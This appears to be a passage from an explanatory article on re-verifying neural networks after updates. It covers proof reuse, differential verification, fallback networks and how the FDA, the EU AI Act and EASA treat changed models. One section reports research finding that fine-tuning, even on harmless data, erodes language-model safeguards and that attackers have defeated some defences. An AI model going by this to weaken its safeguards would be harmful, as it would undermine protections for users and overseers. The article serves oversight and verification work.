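Part of the old proof that the tent satisfies the weaker limit y ≤ 1 can be reused. For x from 0 to 1, that proof showed that the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so y was at most 0.8. The retrained network has the same first layer, so these two ranges still hold. Only the last step needs checking again, and it now gives y ≤ 0.9, which is within the limit.

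Suppose retraining had also turned the first ReLU into ReLU(1.05x). Its output can reach 1.05, which is outside the stored range. The program widens that range and carries it forward, which gives y ≤ 0.945, so the proof still succeeds. In a deep network, the program can stop as soon as the widened ranges fit inside the stored ones again. If they never do, the engineer may have to verify the whole network from scratch.

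Cheng and Yan tried this on a one-tenth-scale car that followed a track using a camera. After four rounds of fine-tuning (further training in small steps), the new checks took 37.5%, 4.2%, 4.7% and 8.5% as long as the original proof. These figures assume that all the parts run in parallel, and so count only the slowest one. The paper's most prominent figure, 0.16%, is for a different task, in which the weights stayed the same and the range of inputs grew.

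The proof also covered only the layers after the image-processing part of the network, which Cheng and Yan kept frozen. They set the input range for those layers by adding a margin to the values recorded on the track. An unusual image could produce values outside that range, and then the proof would not apply.

### Restarting from the old search

Branch and bound produces a different kind of record, the tree of cases into which it split the problem. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, save this tree and start the next proof from its final cases.

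In an earlier section, the verifier had to split the range from −1 to 1 at x = 0 before it could prove that the tent stays at or below 1. It computed three sets of bounds, one for the whole range and one for each half. If the weights then change slightly, the verifier can start with the two halves and skip the attempt on the whole range, which would probably fail again.

Reusing the old tree cannot produce a false proof, because the verifier computes new bounds for every final case, and together those cases cover every input. If the tree is a poor guide, verification takes longer.

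Skipping the failed cases saves just under half of the bound computations. To save more, Ugare and colleagues also remove splits that did little to tighten the bounds. In their best case, this cut the tree from 345 nodes to 28 and the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7.

Two later methods use more of the old search:

- Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, start with the cases that came closest to failing on the old network. If the new network breaks the property, the verifier is likely to find out sooner.
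- Li and Li (2025), in *MUC-G4*, save contradictions. If the old network could not break the property while a certain few ReLUs were on or off, their program checks whether this is still true of the new network. If so, it can discard every case that contains that combination.

The tests mostly involve compression, in which engineers round the weights to fewer digits or remove some of them (pruning) so that a network runs on cheaper hardware. In the table, a speed-up of 2 means that verification with reuse took half as long as starting fresh, and a figure below 1 means that reuse made verification slower.

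| Method | Change to the network | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Ugare and colleagues | Weights rounded to 16 bits, five image classifiers | 1.9 to 4.4 |
| Ugare and colleagues | Weights rounded to 8 bits, same classifiers | 1.3 to 2.0 |
| Ugare and colleagues | Every weight randomly changed by 2% | 1.3 to 2.0 |
| Ugare and colleagues | Every weight randomly changed by 10% | 0.6 to 1.05 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Rounding or pruning, 15 image classifiers | 1.7 to 36 |
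| Li and Li | Rounding, ACAS Xu properties 1 and 2 | 14.1 on average |
| Li and Li | A fifth of connections removed, small MNIST networks | 9.2 on average |

Each row compares a method with a basic verifier that starts from scratch, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. Li and Li wrote their own basic solver and say its overall performance may be unsatisfactory. Zhang and colleagues chose ε for each image so that the original search was fairly long, which leaves more to reuse. Their largest gains came from networks that violated the property. Where the property held, their method was about as fast as that of Ugare and colleagues, because a proof has to cover every case, whatever order the verifier checks them in.

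They also report that α,β-CROWN, starting from scratch, was usually no faster than the basic verifier. But they describe a machine with 60 processor cores and mention no graphics card, so these results don't show that reuse beats the best current tools on hardware suited to those tools.

In the 10% row, which matters most for systems that keep learning, reuse was slower than a fresh start on four of the five networks. Ugare and colleagues point out that even a 2% change to every weight alters a network more than rounding or typical fine-tuning does, so this was a harsh test. Still, the result suggests that reuse suits compression and light fine-tuning much better than months of learning on new data.

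Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, explain why new weights are harder to handle than a new question, such as one with a larger ε. Their solver represents verification as a set of linear constraints. A larger ε changes only their constants, and a formula from the old search gives valid bounds for the new ones. New weights change the coefficients of the unknowns, so the old bounds may be false and the solver must recompute them, though it can keep the shape of the search tree. Reuse still saved time in most of their tests, but these used a general-purpose solver that nobody had compared with the leading verifiers.

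Reusing proofs can save little time even when the weights stay fixed. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) studied a method that saves a proved range of values at a middle layer and ends any later proof whose values at that layer fall inside it. If half of the proofs end at layer 3 of 7, this saves at most 29% of the work, and building and searching the saved ranges takes extra time. For some networks, the method made verification slower. An improved version that decides when to use saved ranges was only 1.13 times as fast as the earlier method on average.

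### Bounding the difference between two networks

A verifier can prove that the new network stays close to the old one instead of proving everything again. The old proof then still holds if it has enough margin to cover the difference between the two networks.

Running the verifier on each network separately works badly. For the two tents, interval bounds put the old output between −0.8 and 0.8 and the new one between −0.9 and 0.9, so the outputs could apparently differ by 1.7. But the two networks receive the same x, and subtracting one formula from the other gives

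new y − old y = 0.1·ReLU(x) − 0.2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

which interval bounds put between −0.1 and 0.1. The old network never exceeds 0.4, so the new one never exceeds 0.5, and the pressure limit holds.

Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, follow this difference through every layer, with tighter bounds than intervals. They tested whether pruned networks stayed within a set distance of the originals. Their tool VeryDiff proved 150 cases on ACAS Xu and 352 on MNIST, compared with 121 and 175 for α,β-CROWN. On the ACAS Xu cases that both tools solved, VeryDiff was typically 15 times as fast. On MNIST, it found fewer counterexamples than α,β-CROWN, 62 compared with 110.

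A classifier's label is harder to carry over than its scores. As with SortNet, the label is certain to stay the same only where the top score exceeded the next by more than twice the largest possible change in any score. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses this rule to carry a robustness proof from a pruned network back to the larger original. But near a boundary between two labels, the top two scores are almost equal, so even a tiny change can switch the label. Teuber and colleagues found that tracking the difference between two networks did not help when the networks had to agree on the label everywhere.

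They therefore require agreement only where the old network is confident. A confidence of at least 90% means that the winning score exceeds every other score by at least log 9, or about 2.2, so the label cannot change if no score moves by more than 1.09. With this weaker requirement, VeryDiff proved 77 cases on networks that classify particle collisions, compared with 18 for α,β-CROWN. For three networks, though, the guarantees were nearly empty because both tools succeeded only for confidence above 99.99999%. To meet the requirement, the new network must also repeat any mistakes the old one makes confidently.

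### Keeping the old network as a fallback

Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez keep the original network and freeze its weights. A learned addition changes the values inside the network, and a separate checker determines for each request whether to release the new answer. If the check fails, the user gets the original network's answer.

The checker guarantees that no category's probability falls too far:

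new probability ≥ e^(−H) · old probability

where H is a limit that the engineer chooses. If H is 0.1, a category that had 80% keeps at least 72%. Any label that had more than about 55.3% stays above one half, so it cannot change.

They tested the method on a network that sorts research papers by subject. The average loss fell by 0.0065 per request, and with 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of requests got worse by more than a small tolerance. Each request took 1.42 times as long as running the old network alone.

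They acknowledge that a simpler rule gives the same protection. If the system mixes 90.5% of the old probabilities with 9.5% of anything else, no probability can fall further than the limit for H = 0.1 allows. A learned correction of the outputs with the same guarantee lowered the loss by 0.0056 and took 1.25 times as long as the old network, so changing the network's inner values added little. Both methods protect the old answers, including the wrong ones, and neither will much improve a network that needs large corrections.

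### What regulators accept

Regulators have to decide whether an approval survives an update, and most of them rely on tests and documents rather than proofs.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices get some updates approved in advance. In its guidance on predetermined change control plans, finalized in December 2024, the FDA recommends a plan in three parts. The first describes the planned changes. The second explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it against pass marks set beforehand, and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the company can then make the listed changes without a new application if it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. An update that misses a pass mark should not be released. In the guidance, the FDA relies mainly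 on performance on suitable test data as evidence and does not ask for formal proof.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 43(4), a system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn, changes don't count as substantial if the provider settled them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. That documentation must also explain how the system will keep meeting the requirements. The Act calls for tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance, but it doesn't require formal proof either. Many providers assess themselves, so the planned changes may get no outside review.

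These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is stricter. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models that are trained beforehand and stay fixed from the time of approval, which excludes learning in operation. Engineers can still retrain a model on the ground, but this changes an approved design, and the change needs its own approval. EASA expects evidence about the training data, the training process, performance on separate test data, and stability when inputs vary. Formal methods can supply some of this evidence, but the paper does not require them.

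The FDA, the AI Act and EASA differ less than they seem to, since none of them allows a system to learn without restriction after approval. The FDA and the AI Act accept changes described beforehand, while EASA wants to see the changed model itself. Aircraft designs change slowly, so EASA loses relatively little by waiting.

### Fine-tuned language models

The problem is harder for language models, because companies fine-tune them constantly and nobody has a formal specification for most of their safety behaviour. The evidence for that behaviour consists of test results, which apply only to the version tested.

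In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and others showed that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the training data is harmless and widely used. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues reviewed later work in 2025 and reported that fine-tuning quickly erodes many safeguards even when users mean no harm, and that more sophisticated attackers have defeated some proposed defences. Fine-tuning doesn't always weaken safeguards, and its effect depends on the data and the method. But a company that adapts an approved model to answer questions about insurance has to repeat the safety tests as well as check the insurance answers, because the original safety results may no longer hold.

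A customer may also want to know how much a model differs from the tested version. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that an updated model differs from its base only in a permitted way, for instance in a limited number of weights or by a limited total amount. The company can provide such a proof without revealing the weights. The proof shows only that the update was of a permitted kind, and a permitted update may still do harm.

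### What would justify approval in advance

The best evidence would combine that kind of proof with a safe weight region. A regulator could approve the region once, and the company would then only need to show that each update stays inside it. If the region is a box, this takes one comparison per weight. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024) proposes something close to this. It attaches certificates to a verified network and applies a penalty when retraining moves the weights beyond what the certificates allow. So far, useful regions exist only for small networks or for the last layers of larger ones.

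For everything else, the regulator has to trust a procedure, which an independent team could test by fully reviewing past updates that had passed it. If the team reviewed 60 and found nothing wrong, the rate of bad updates would be below about 5% with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 updates, which is 25 years for a company that releases one a month. The estimate also assumes that future updates resemble past ones.

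A quicker test is to submit deliberately faulty updates and count how many the procedure rejects. People who didn't design the procedure should create these updates, and some of the faults should barely affect average accuracy.

Checking an update against the pass marks also requires fresh test data. Suppose a bad update has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a company tries 20 bad updates and releases the first that passes, it has a 64% chance of releasing one. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts, or make the test harder with each one.

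Small changes also add up. The tent's first update raised the peak by 0.05, from 0.4 to 0.45, which is within the limit. Two more updates of the same size would raise it to 0.5 and then 0.55, which breaks the limit. An approval in advance should therefore require comparing every update with the version the regulator originally examined, not just with the one before it.
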